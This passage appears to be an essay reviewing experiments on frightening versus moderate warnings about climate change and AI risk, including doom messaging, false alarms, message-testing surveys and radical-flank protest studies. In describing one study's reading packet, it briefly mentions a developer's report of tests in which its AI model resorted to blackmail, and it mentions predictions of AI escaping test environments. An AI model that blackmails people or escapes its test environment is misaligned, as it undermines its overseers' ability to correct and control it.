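Even if Feinberg and Willer were right about that minority, campaigners might still have good reason to use frightening messages. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, the charity that made the videos, told Kaplan that strong messages can still activate people who already agree, and that one of the charity's similar advertisements was aimed at Congress. Similarly, a group campaigning about AI can put off many more people and still succeed if it needs a few thousand committed volunteers rather than half the electorate.

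### A doom message in 63 countries

The international climate experiment with the tree-planting task is a better test because it was far larger and measured several outcomes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results, from 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers compared 11 messages or exercises with a passage from *Great Expectations*.

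One of the 11 was a collection of scientific claims written to provoke fear and gloom. Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), an account by one of the researchers, reproduces part of it, including the warning that people who fear only melting glaciers and rising seas are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The table compares the collection's average effects with those of the most successful message for each outcome.

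| Outcome | Doom message | Most successful message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | No clear effect | Disasters in the reader's own region: +2.3 |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | No clear effect | Writing a letter to a future adult: +2.6 |
| Willingness to share climate information | +12.1% | The doom message itself |
| Pages of the tree-planting task (0–8) | Fewer | None did better than the comparison group |

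The doom message looks like a success in the third row and a mistake in the fourth. But people were agreeing to share a tip that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut the emissions from a person's food by 60%, not the doom message itself. People who read the doom message were therefore more willing to pass on practical advice, which is more useful than spreading panic. However, saying yes to a question about sharing takes little effort, and the researchers left out the third of participants who didn't use social media.

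Resilience interprets the drop in tree planting as a sign that doom demoralises people, but Vlasceanu and colleagues are more cautious. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and the task came at the end of the survey, so some participants may have run out of patience. Three other messages reduced it too. One was the letter, in which people told a child who would read it in 2055 what they were doing to leave a healthy planet, and despair is unlikely to explain its effect. When the researchers adjusted for the time people had spent, some of the negative effects remained and five of the shorter messages appeared to increase tree planting. Despair may have contributed to the doom message's result, but the experiment can't separate it from tiredness.

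The doom message also backfired among people with low or middling belief in climate change, up to about 65 on the scale, lowering their support for climate policies. This is one of the few backfire effects found in a large experiment, and it occurred among the people a campaigner would most want to persuade. However, the message made even sceptics more willing to share information. The backfire finding also depends on a statistical model, because the researchers did not ask people in the message groups what they believed beforehand and had to estimate it. Average belief was about 86, so relatively few participants were in the range where the backfire appeared.

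A frightening warning can avoid these problems. The message that increased belief in climate change the most told Americans about a record heatwave and two hurricanes that killed 232 people, then asked them to write about how climate change would affect their own friends and family. It was also frightening, but it described events that had already happened in places the reader knew. The messages differed in so many ways that nobody can say which feature made this one more effective at increasing belief. Despite that increase, it also reduced tree planting.

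In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the effects on American participants. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Simply assuming that nothing would work was at least as accurate. This is a reason for some suspicion of confident advice about which tone moves people to act, from either side of the argument over AI warnings.

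In most of these experiments, people saw one message once. Science 2.0's *Climate Doomsday Narratives Are Working, Say Media Academics* (2023) describes two studies led by Christofer Skurka of Penn State University, in which people saw threatening climate news for three days or threatening headlines for seven. In the second study, people became more likely to think they could make a difference, although Skurka says you would expect daily bad news without solutions to make them feel less able to help. They may have been reassuring themselves, as Skurka's team suggests, or answering the same questions every day may have made them think harder about what they could do. A week is also a short time compared with the years the public has been hearing about AI.

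### When the date passes

A dire warning can also do damage later if it names a date and the predicted harm doesn't happen by then. The clearest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where false alarms are common enough to study statistically. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The likely reason is that people who had taken shelter for nothing were slower to do so again.

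Experiments suggest that people tolerate a fair number of false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants use a computer program's advice to decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not make participants significantly more likely to follow the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast did, and it also improved their decisions.

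Climate campaigners have often attached dates to their warnings. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. Some deadlines came from careless summaries. In 2018, the UN's climate panel calculated that to keep warming to 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Activists and journalists turned this into "12 years to save the planet", although the panel had not said that action after 2030 would be useless. In a 2019 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned that such deadlines make people cynical when they pass, and may persuade them that it is too late to act.

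That warning was based on argument rather than an experiment, and the damage so far seems limited. Most Americans still believe that climate change is happening, even though the deadlines for dozens of predictions have passed. They may never have heard most of the predictions, or may have distinguished between a few excitable speakers and the scientists. Critics remember the failed predictions better than the public does, and repeat them.

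The more likely a forecaster said a catastrophe was, the more trust the forecaster should lose if it doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%, a critic puts it at 1%, and a listener gives each figure a 50% chance of being right. The forecaster therefore thinks ten years without a catastrophe is 90% likely, and the critic thinks it is 99% likely. If those years pass safely, Bayes' rule lowers the listener's confidence in the forecaster's figure to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%. If the forecaster had said 95%, it would fall to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%.

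Hubinger's estimate was above 10% within the next decade, so an uneventful decade might do his reputation little harm if people remember the number, though they may not. Coxon wrote that AI developers think their work "could kill us all" before 2030, and by 2031 his critics may well misremember this as a claim that it would. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much more confident claim, but ties it to the building of a superintelligence rather than to a year, so the passing of a date can't refute it. Some readers will see that as a strength, and others will complain that the book can never be proved wrong.

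The public can only ever see forecasts of human extinction fail, because nobody would survive a correct one. A meteorologist who gives ten tornado warnings and is right about three gets credit for those three, but people who forecast extinction can build a reputation only through smaller predictions, such as that AI systems will break out of their test environments.

A warning can also look like a false alarm when people heed it and prevent the harm. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, and many people now remember the millennium bug as a panic about nothing. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover.

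### Erring on the side of least drama

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and their colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to understate the changes they were predicting, particularly in the reports of the UN's climate panel, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists are trained to be restrained and sceptical, and their colleagues regard a dramatic claim as a sign of poor judgement, so they demand more evidence before publishing alarming results than dull ones. Brysse and colleagues thought that accusations of alarmism from people who reject climate science may have added to the pressure to be cautious.

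The panel's 2007 report is an example. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet model it well. The report stated the omission, but many readers would have seen only the numbers, and for them leaving out the acceleration had the same effect as estimating it at zero.

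Brysse and colleagues examined selected cases, so they could not show that scientists understate everything. The same 2007 report also contained a badly sourced claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the panel had to withdraw. Forecasts of Arctic sea ice have erred in both directions. By 2007 the summer ice was shrinking faster than most climate models had projected. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, an ice specialist at the University of Cambridge, predicted that the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016, but it did not disappear. Critics could mock Wadhams for the missed date, while few people outside the field noticed that the models had been too cautious.

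That difference gives a cautious scientist a reason to stay cautious, even when caution makes a statement less accurate. Coxon describes the same incentive when he complains that senior AI researchers soften their words, although one person's account can't show how common it is. If he is right, people who assume that experts exaggerate, and so discount what those researchers say in public, are adjusting in the wrong direction.

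## Experiments on severe and moderate warnings about AI

If Coxon is right that senior AI researchers soften their words in public, they presumably expect speaking plainly to harm them in some way. The experiments so far suggest that it doesn't make people less likely to believe them. Most researchers who have shown people a frightening text about AI found that readers became more worried, whether the text was about surveillance or human extinction. It is much less clear whether an alarmist tone helps or hurts, because researchers have usually varied the tone and the danger described at the same time.

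Early tests were crude. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested one-sentence arguments in a nationally representative American survey. Among people who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no argument and 59% of those who read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The three-point drop is small, but the warning was only one sentence long.

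The 2023 study *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* used stronger material. It showed Americans and Dutch people media items about existential risk and questioned them before and after. Like the Harvard survey, it had no comparison group, so some of the change in their answers may have occurred because they wanted to please the researchers.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, reports running a pilot study in which 100 people each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. Asked whether the text had changed their level of concern, 79% said they were more concerned. But the possible answers were "less concerned", "no change" and three degrees of "more concerned", so random answers would have shown more concern 60% of the time. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

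A story about people gradually losing control of AI did best of the four texts, ahead of an argument from expert opinion. But with only 25 readers per text, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The differences Wilson found could easily be due to chance.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

As warnings of extinction from AI filled the news in 2023, critics objected that they drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and that this suited the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis and designed their experiments with news headlines mainly to test it. If people have a fixed amount of concern, those who have just read about extinction should care less about biased software than those who have read nothing.

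The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with no headlines. A dash means the round has no comparable figure.

| Rating | Round 1 (3,000 people) | Round 2 (3,000) | Round 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
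| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The distraction hypothesis predicts negative values in the last three rows, but only one value there is negative. Only the two results in the first row and the 0.18 below them remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the 0.18 goes against the hypothesis. People may have reasoned that a technology able to wipe out humanity could certainly spread misinformation.

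The only negative estimate is the second-round result that narrowly missed significance. In that round, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower but, if anything, thought those harms more likely. They may have been comparing the harms with extinction, since a biased hiring program seems less serious next to the death of everyone, but no less probable. Neither change reappeared in the third round, so both may have been due to chance.

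The increase in belief was also modest, at 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 6% of the scale's length. In the third round, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about existential harm on a scale from 1 to 10. Answers rose by 0.31, or about 3% of the scale's length, and this rise was no longer significant after the correction.

These results are evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction distract individuals from other AI risks, but the critics were also concerned about newspapers and governments. A participant can give every risk the highest rating, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Extinction could therefore displace bias from news coverage and legislation even if no reader became less worried about bias. Testing this would require counting articles and hearings, which a survey experiment cannot do.

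### Longer warnings

People who read a whole article tend to change their views more than people who read a sentence. In an experiment on about 3,000 Americans, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, some participants read an invented news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for work, health, safety and education, and others read one about its risks in the same areas. A comparison group read only a definition of AI.

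The article on risks gave a moderate warning about problems such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. It made people's expectations of AI more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits made them more positive by only 0.40. The article on risks raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the article on benefits had no clear effect on it. In an American experiment on AI's environmental effects, negative information also increased support for regulation, and it reduced support for subsidising AI-based technology.

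The article on risks also made people agree more, by 0.22 points, that science replaces old problems with new ones. This is a doubt about what science produces, not about whether scientists tell the truth, but campaigners who rely on scientists' authority might still not welcome it.

The way the researchers excluded participants may have exaggerated these effects. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't screen out equally hasty people in the comparison group, which had no article to read. This left 829 people in the benefits group, 877 in the risks group and 1,330 in the comparison group. If the people removed also cared less about AI, the groups were no longer quite alike.

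Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested much more extensive warnings. They gave Americans seven or eight pages to read, with comprehension questions after each article, and excluded people who got more than two of the nine questions wrong. Of the remaining 815 participants, 97 had read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on tests in which its own model resorted to blackmail. The others read neutral explanations of chatbots or of the systems that recommend films and products.

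| Average answer on a five-point scale | Doomsday packet, before and after | Change | Change with the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 → 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 → 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 → 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

Hou and colleagues judged the first two changes with Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratio for the smoke alarm, except that the competing claims are "the packet changed people's answers" and "it didn't". The answers on testing were 37 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it didn't, and the answers on society were about 147,000 times more probable. Expectations about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other workers apparently stayed the same, which is more evidence that a warning about one danger doesn't necessarily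 change people's opinion of another.

Agreement probably fell in the third row because Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time, not because seven pages on catastrophe calmed people down. Beforehand, participants said whether they agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, the statements included one that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the Doomsday packet. Hou and colleagues called this result inconclusive because they compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The smaller drop among Doomsday readers than among readers of the neutral packets suggests that the warning made people more worried about losing control.

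The wording of the questions about testing also changed between the two surveys, but the neutral groups became more confident in testing, so the new wording cannot explain why the Doomsday readers lost confidence. This result may matter for policy. The bus driver in Ohio wanted the government to test powerful AI systems before companies release them. If she read the packet, she might want this more urgently, or she might conclude that tests don't work and lose interest. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policies, so their surveys don't show which reaction is more common.

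### Eighteen messages in competition

All these experiments compared a warning with no warning or with something neutral, but a campaigner who can afford only one advertisement needs to know which warning works best. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out by testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

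They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This is easier than ranking all 18, and people can't call everything "very compelling", as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

Picking the best and worst of four messages ranks five of the six possible pairs, because the best ranks above the other three and the worst also ranks below the two in the middle. Fifteen such questions rank 75 pairs, although some will be repeats.

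The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to 1, for one always picked as best. Suppose three readers see the same four messages. The figures below show by how many points, out of 100, each message would change each reader's support for an AI safety law if read alone.

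| Message | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Everyone's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +8 | +3 | +2 | Best | 1 |
| Children | +7 | +2 | +1 | Neither | 0 |
| Inequality | +6 | +1 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| Extinction | +5 | 0 | −20 | Worst | −1 |

If each reader picks the messages that would move them most and least, all three give identical answers. But the extinction message would persuade reader A, have no effect on reader B and badly put off reader C. The researcher sees only the answers, in the last two columns, and so cannot tell the readers apart. Every question also produces one best and one worst, so the scores must add up to zero. Some messages would therefore score below zero even if all 18 were highly persuasive.

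In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth out of six. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so their wording seemed to matter less.

This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. They found that extinction headlines increase belief compared with no headlines, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that people prefer to hear about something else. Hoes and Gilardi's own participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, so we would expect them to rank a message about existential harm lower too. Reader A would fit both results.

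Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their test cannot establish that. It did not measure beliefs before and after people saw the messages, and it did not require anyone to act. Instead, it relied on participants' judgments of which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, and people are poor judges of this. In Battiston's experiment, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

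The same paper gives a reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. People in focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A worker could therefore find the message about jobs the most compelling and respond by retraining rather than by supporting political action.

The ranking of the other themes also makes it hard to attribute the low score to severity. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of mental health and inequality, even though such weapons could kill millions of people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that world events had made people think about weapons. But if talk of mass death made people stop listening, as their terror management argument implies, those messages should also have done badly. A simpler explanation is that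 people believe in nuclear and biological weapons and are less sure about superintelligence.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One mental health message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the theme's average. Without it, people chose mental health messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. A better message about extinction might raise that theme's average too.

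Trippenbach and colleagues are openly campaigners. They want rules that would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and they hope public anger about jobs and children will lead to those rules. For instance, a law that makes companies test chatbots for harm to teenagers could create inspectors who later test for worse dangers. They admit that it might instead lead only to age limits and content warnings. They want to win, so they have a good reason to find out what works. But they present their test as validation of a strategy they had already argued for, and another researcher might have interpreted the same scores more cautiously.

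### One victim or many

A message about jobs or children may do well because people can picture it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment on this, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about a danger from AI, such as a biased facial recognition system, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI's help. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to show how many people the problem affected.

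Both versions made readers more concerned, but the stories about one person had a slightly larger effect. Readers also rated those stories as more vivid, and in a statistical model the difference in vividness accounted for the whole advantage. This doesn't prove that vividness was the cause, because Ward's team assigned people to stories, not to levels of vividness. Stories about one person might also be easier to follow, which could explain the advantage instead.

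The most compelling story described someone poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was set in the future, while the others came from news reports. So readers could find a danger compelling even though they had never experienced it and it had not yet happened, at least when the story showed it harming a particular person.

Extinction is harder to tell in this way because it would kill eight billion people and leave no survivors to interview. A writer can describe how one family dies, but only by choosing a specific chain of events, and each added detail makes the story less probable and gives a sceptic something to dispute. One reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* commented that very specific scenarios of AI takeover seem to backfire, though this is only one person's impression. In Wilson's pilot, the most specific text, the story about losing control,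 did best, but the differences were too uncertain to show whether specific detail helps.

Real victims have affected what people look up. Trippenbach and colleagues found that hardly anybody searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press was covering the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been confiding in a chatbot. Neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November had produced a comparable rise. Search figures are volatile, as Trippenbach's team admits, and some searchers were probably journalists and lawyers. The death also led to a lawsuit, which gave people a practical reason to look up the law.

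Making a danger feel close does not always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own future with help from an AI system that had some information about their lives. In one experiment, participants imagined waiting 14 months for a medical appointment because the government had cut training grants. In another, they imagined living through an attack on the satellites that their phones and banks relied on.

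Compared with a story written by experts, this made both dangers feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for policies rose by 0.54 in the experiment on satellites but only 0.16 in the one on grants. When the comparison was with writing about something unrelated, the rise in support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because Americans are less divided about them, but the questions in that experiment were also different and more detailed.

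In both cases, people who knew little about the subject changed their views the most, like the newcomers at Harvard. AI is probably more like satellites than science funding in this respect. A story that puts the reader in the middle of an AI disaster might therefore affect support for policy as well as worry, provided the parties have not yet made AI a partisan issue.

### Whether an alarmist tone repels people

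Critics of severe warnings often make a different claim, that exaggeration itself puts people off. Testing this requires keeping the danger the same and varying how alarmist the language is. Hoes and Gilardi instead varied the danger and kept the style of the *New York Times*. Hou's Doomsday packet differed from the neutral packets in subject, opinions and language.

An experiment by a master's student at the University of Oxford came closest to comparing severe and moderate warnings about AI. In it, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or none. All three articles said that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or because it got out of control. One focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to prevent it, and one began with the danger and then turned to those efforts.

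The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest rating, seven out of seven, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The share who called the risk extremely low was a third of the comparison group's. Readers also found this article less credible, which limited its effect. A warning can therefore raise concern even when people see it as alarmist. The sceptic in the worked example responded to the stranger's warning in the same way, becoming a little more worried and much less trusting.

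The results for policy were more mixed. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article most increased support for a six-month pause in development, while feeling hopeful reduced support for a pause. The best article for a campaigner might therefore depend on whether they want a pause or an agency.

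The study could not isolate the effect of tone, because the hopeful article also described safety work that the frightening one left out. There was only one article of each kind, so any other difference between them, such as a clumsy paragraph, could also have affected the results. The student warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Other researchers have kept the danger fixed and varied other aspects of the wording. The main part of Hou and colleagues' experiment compared two versions of the same neutral articles. One version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Critics often say that wording like the first version's feeds hype. The choice of wording made little or no difference to people's opinions on 12 of the 13 measures, and the result on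 the last was unclear. In a German experiment with 862 people, by contrast, readers trusted AI slightly more when an article described it in machine-like terms.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their experiment supports this only for one feature of style, describing a machine as though it could think, and only in articles that took no position on whether AI was dangerous. That feature is very different from the strident tone of a warning that AI will kill everyone.

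FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) focused on a single harm, bias, in research that included surveys of 7,867 Americans. Among the metaphors it tested in interviews, one said that AI magnifies society's biases like a telescope, and another that AI puts them "on steroids". The second is plainly more dramatic. But FrameWorks chose its metaphors to help people understand how AI works, and its surveys measured people's understanding and their support for policies to prevent harm, not whether they thought the writer was exaggerating.

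Within each theme, the 18-message test by Trippenbach and colleagues also compared different tactics, such as stating a risk, telling a story or pointing out how many people agreed. For jobs and children, a plain statement of the risk worked better than the alternatives. Overall, the theme made more difference than the tactic. None of the tactics was simply a more alarming version of another, so the test can't show what happens when a writer makes the same warning more alarming.

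None of these experiments described the same AI danger, with the same probability, in both calm and alarmist language, so the claim that hyperbole itself repels people remains untested for AI. The advice that campaigners should moderate their language may be right, but it is based on experience, research on other subjects, or studies that changed the danger along with the tone.

A proper test would be fairly easy to design. Both versions of the warning would have to state the same probability, because readers otherwise guess it from the tone. The sentence "We put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%" could appear in a dry paragraph or in a furious one. Researchers would ask readers how much they thought the writer was exaggerating, and would also measure belief, policy support and some real action. They would need several pairs of texts, so that the result did not depend on one good or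 bad writer.

If tone changed people's answers by a tenth of a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 1,600 readers for each version, or about 3,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third round alone, so the cost is not prohibitive.

Such an experiment would still not show whether a severe warning attracts more readers, which may be one of its advantages. Researchers pay participants to read what they are given, but in ordinary life people choose what to read. If a blunt headline attracts five times as many readers as a calm one, the calm article has to persuade five times as large a share of its readers to change as many minds. But some people who see the blunt headline will decide that the writer is exaggerating and never open the article. To count them, researchers would have to publish both versions where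 people are free to scroll past.

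## Studies of messengers who seem extreme

People who ignore a warning may be reacting more to the messenger than to the wording. Researchers have tested this mainly with protesters. They agree that people dislike disruptive protesters, but disagree about whether that dislike spreads to the cause and whether milder groups with the same cause suffer or benefit.

### Claims, demands and tactics

A messenger can seem extreme because of a claim, a demand or a tactic. Yudkowsky and Soares make the extreme claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but they use an ordinary tactic, publishing a book. Someone who chained herself to an AI company's front door until it released its safety tests would be using an extreme tactic for a mild demand.

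Haines writes in *Radical Flank Effects* that whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate outsiders consider its aims, rhetoric and tactics. A ban on superintelligence may therefore seem extreme to an investor but obvious to a voter who never liked the idea of superintelligence. Most of the experiments on protest varied only the tactics, so they are better evidence of how people react to a blocked road than of how they react to predictions of human extinction.

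### Activists people would rather avoid

In 2013, the psychologist Nadia Bashir and her colleagues published five studies of why people who agree with a cause may avoid its campaigners. In pilot studies, Canadian students and Americans recruited online associated feminists and environmentalists with traits such as being militant, eccentric and unhygienic.

The University of Toronto's *Haters* describes a study in which 89 undergraduates read a profile of a journalist and then an article on women's rights that she had supposedly written. Everyone read the same article, but the profiles differed. Jarrett (2014) explains in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* that the "typical" feminist took part in rallies, while the "atypical" one used gentler methods, such as social events to raise money. Students who thought the typical feminist had written the article were less inclined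 to take actions such as joining a women's rights initiative. Bashir's team found much the same with 140 Americans who read an article by an environmentalist.

Attending a rally is a mild tactic, so campaigners may not need to disrupt anything to put people off. But only about 30 students read each of the three versions of the profile, and they reported what they intended to do, which is often more than people go on to do. Students who saw the writer as a stereotypical activist also had weaker intentions. Bashir's team took this as the explanation, but disliking the article might also have led students to judge its writer more harshly.

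### The activist's dilemma

Feinberg and Willer, who ran the just-world experiments on climate messages, later studied protest with Chloe Kovacheff. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports their six experiments on movements that included animal rights campaigners, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion. The researchers called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, as when protesters block a highway or vandalise property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five, they also supported its central cause less. These effects varied little with people's ideology or their earlier views on the issue.

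The researchers trace the loss to weaker identification, meaning that people felt they had less in common with the protesters. Observers thought extreme protests were immoral and felt less emotionally connected to the movement, so they identified with it less. The dilemma is that the same protests can attract attention and put pressure on institutions, which peaceful marches often fail to do.

James Ozden, who founded the research group Social Change Lab, thinks such experiments leave out reach, the main advantage of extreme protest. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Ozden points out that an attack on a painting gets far more coverage than a quiet march.

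His objection holds for attention. Whether it holds for support depends on whether extreme protests win over a smaller share of their audience than peaceful ones do, or lose supporters overall. Suppose 100,000 people hear about a march and 10 million hear about a blockade. If the march wins over 2% of its audience and the blockade wins over 0.5%, the march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade gains 50,000. If the blockade instead puts off 0.5%, it loses 50,000 supporters, and more coverage would increase the loss.

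A French experiment suggests that extreme protests lose supporters. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 people. Some learned about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and a comparison group learned about none of these. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger when the protest was more extreme.

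### Whether radicals help moderates

The more extreme groups in a movement form its radical flank. They might make moderate groups seem reasonable by comparison (a positive radical flank effect) or tarnish the whole movement (a negative one). Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate American civil rights organisations in the 1960s as radical ones became prominent. Historical evidence like this cannot establish what caused the increase. A radical group may, for example, turn to drastic tactics because a moderate rival is already attracting money and attention.

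Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about a group whose demands and tactics varied, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animal products. Its members either marched peacefully or did things like pouring blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks. The other experiment did the same with climate groups.

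Radical tactics hurt the group that used them but slightly helped the moderate one. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99, while support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. In both experiments, the moderate group gained about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 56th percentile. People also identified with the moderate group more and thought its tactics were less radical. Support for wider goals, such as climate policy or eating less meat, did not fall.

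Radical demands reduced support for the first group from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger drop than radical tactics caused, but unlike radical tactics they did not increase support for the moderate group. This gives some reason to doubt that calls to ban superintelligence will make milder groups more popular. The main results concern support for groups, so they do not rule out that such calls make a milder law seem more acceptable.

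Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes a contrast more likely. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and no hostile politician or newspaper told them that the groups were the same.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, also measured whether the comparison harms the radicals. They had people read an invented news article about two peaceful groups, two violent groups, or one of each. A group's description stayed the same whether the other group was peaceful or violent, so any difference in its support came from the comparison.

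The two studies gave different results. In the first, 485 British people read about two groups protesting a university's plan to serve less environmentally friendly food. The peaceful group had 0.50 standard deviations more support when the other group was violent than when it was also peaceful, while the violent group had about the same support either way. In the second, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The peaceful group had 0.16 standard deviations more support beside a violent group, a difference that could have been due to chance, but the violent group had 0.54 less support beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

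Dasch and colleagues suggest that the groups' history may explain the difference, because the American article said the groups had split up over tactics and the British one did not. The small size of the studies is at least as likely an explanation. With about 150 people reading each version, the studies could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more. The American gain of 0.16 is almost the same as the 0.14 in the earlier experiments, so the second study doesn't contradict them. When the researchers adjusted for how much each person supported the other group, both studies showed a gain for the moderates and a loss for the radicals.

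The French experiment is harder to reconcile with a positive effect, because it also measured support for a more moderate climate group and found no increase. If its five conditions were about equal in size, each had around 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of 0.14. If the effect is real, it may depend on people comparing the two groups directly.

### A motorway blockade

Just Stop Oil was a British group that disrupted roads, museums and sporting events to stop the government licensing new oil and gas projects. For five days in November 2022, its members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov survey a national sample shortly before the protests and again afterwards, and 1,415 people answered both times.

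Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group that took no part in the blockade, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The UN climate summit COP27 was in the news at the same time, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the blockade had an effect. But Social Change Lab also found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more.

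People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the blockade and the summit, which could explain this pattern. Social Change Lab replies that news about the summit should also have increased those people's support for climate policies, but growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not clearly linked to that support. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. The first survey had also asked about both groups, which may have encouraged people to compare them, as in the experiments.

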